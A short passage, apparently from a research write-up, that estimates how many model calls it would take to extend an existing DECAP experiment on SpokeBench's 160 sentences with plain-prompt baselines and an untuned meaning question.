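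None of these studies includes linguistic annotation, but a small version of the experiment would take few model calls. Tyagi and colleagues have already run DECAP with three backbones on SpokeBench's 160 sentences. Giving each backbone a single plain prompt per sentence would take 480 more calls. To add an untuned task, someone could write one question about the meaning of each sentence and have each backbone answer it with and without DECAP's parse, which would take another 960.
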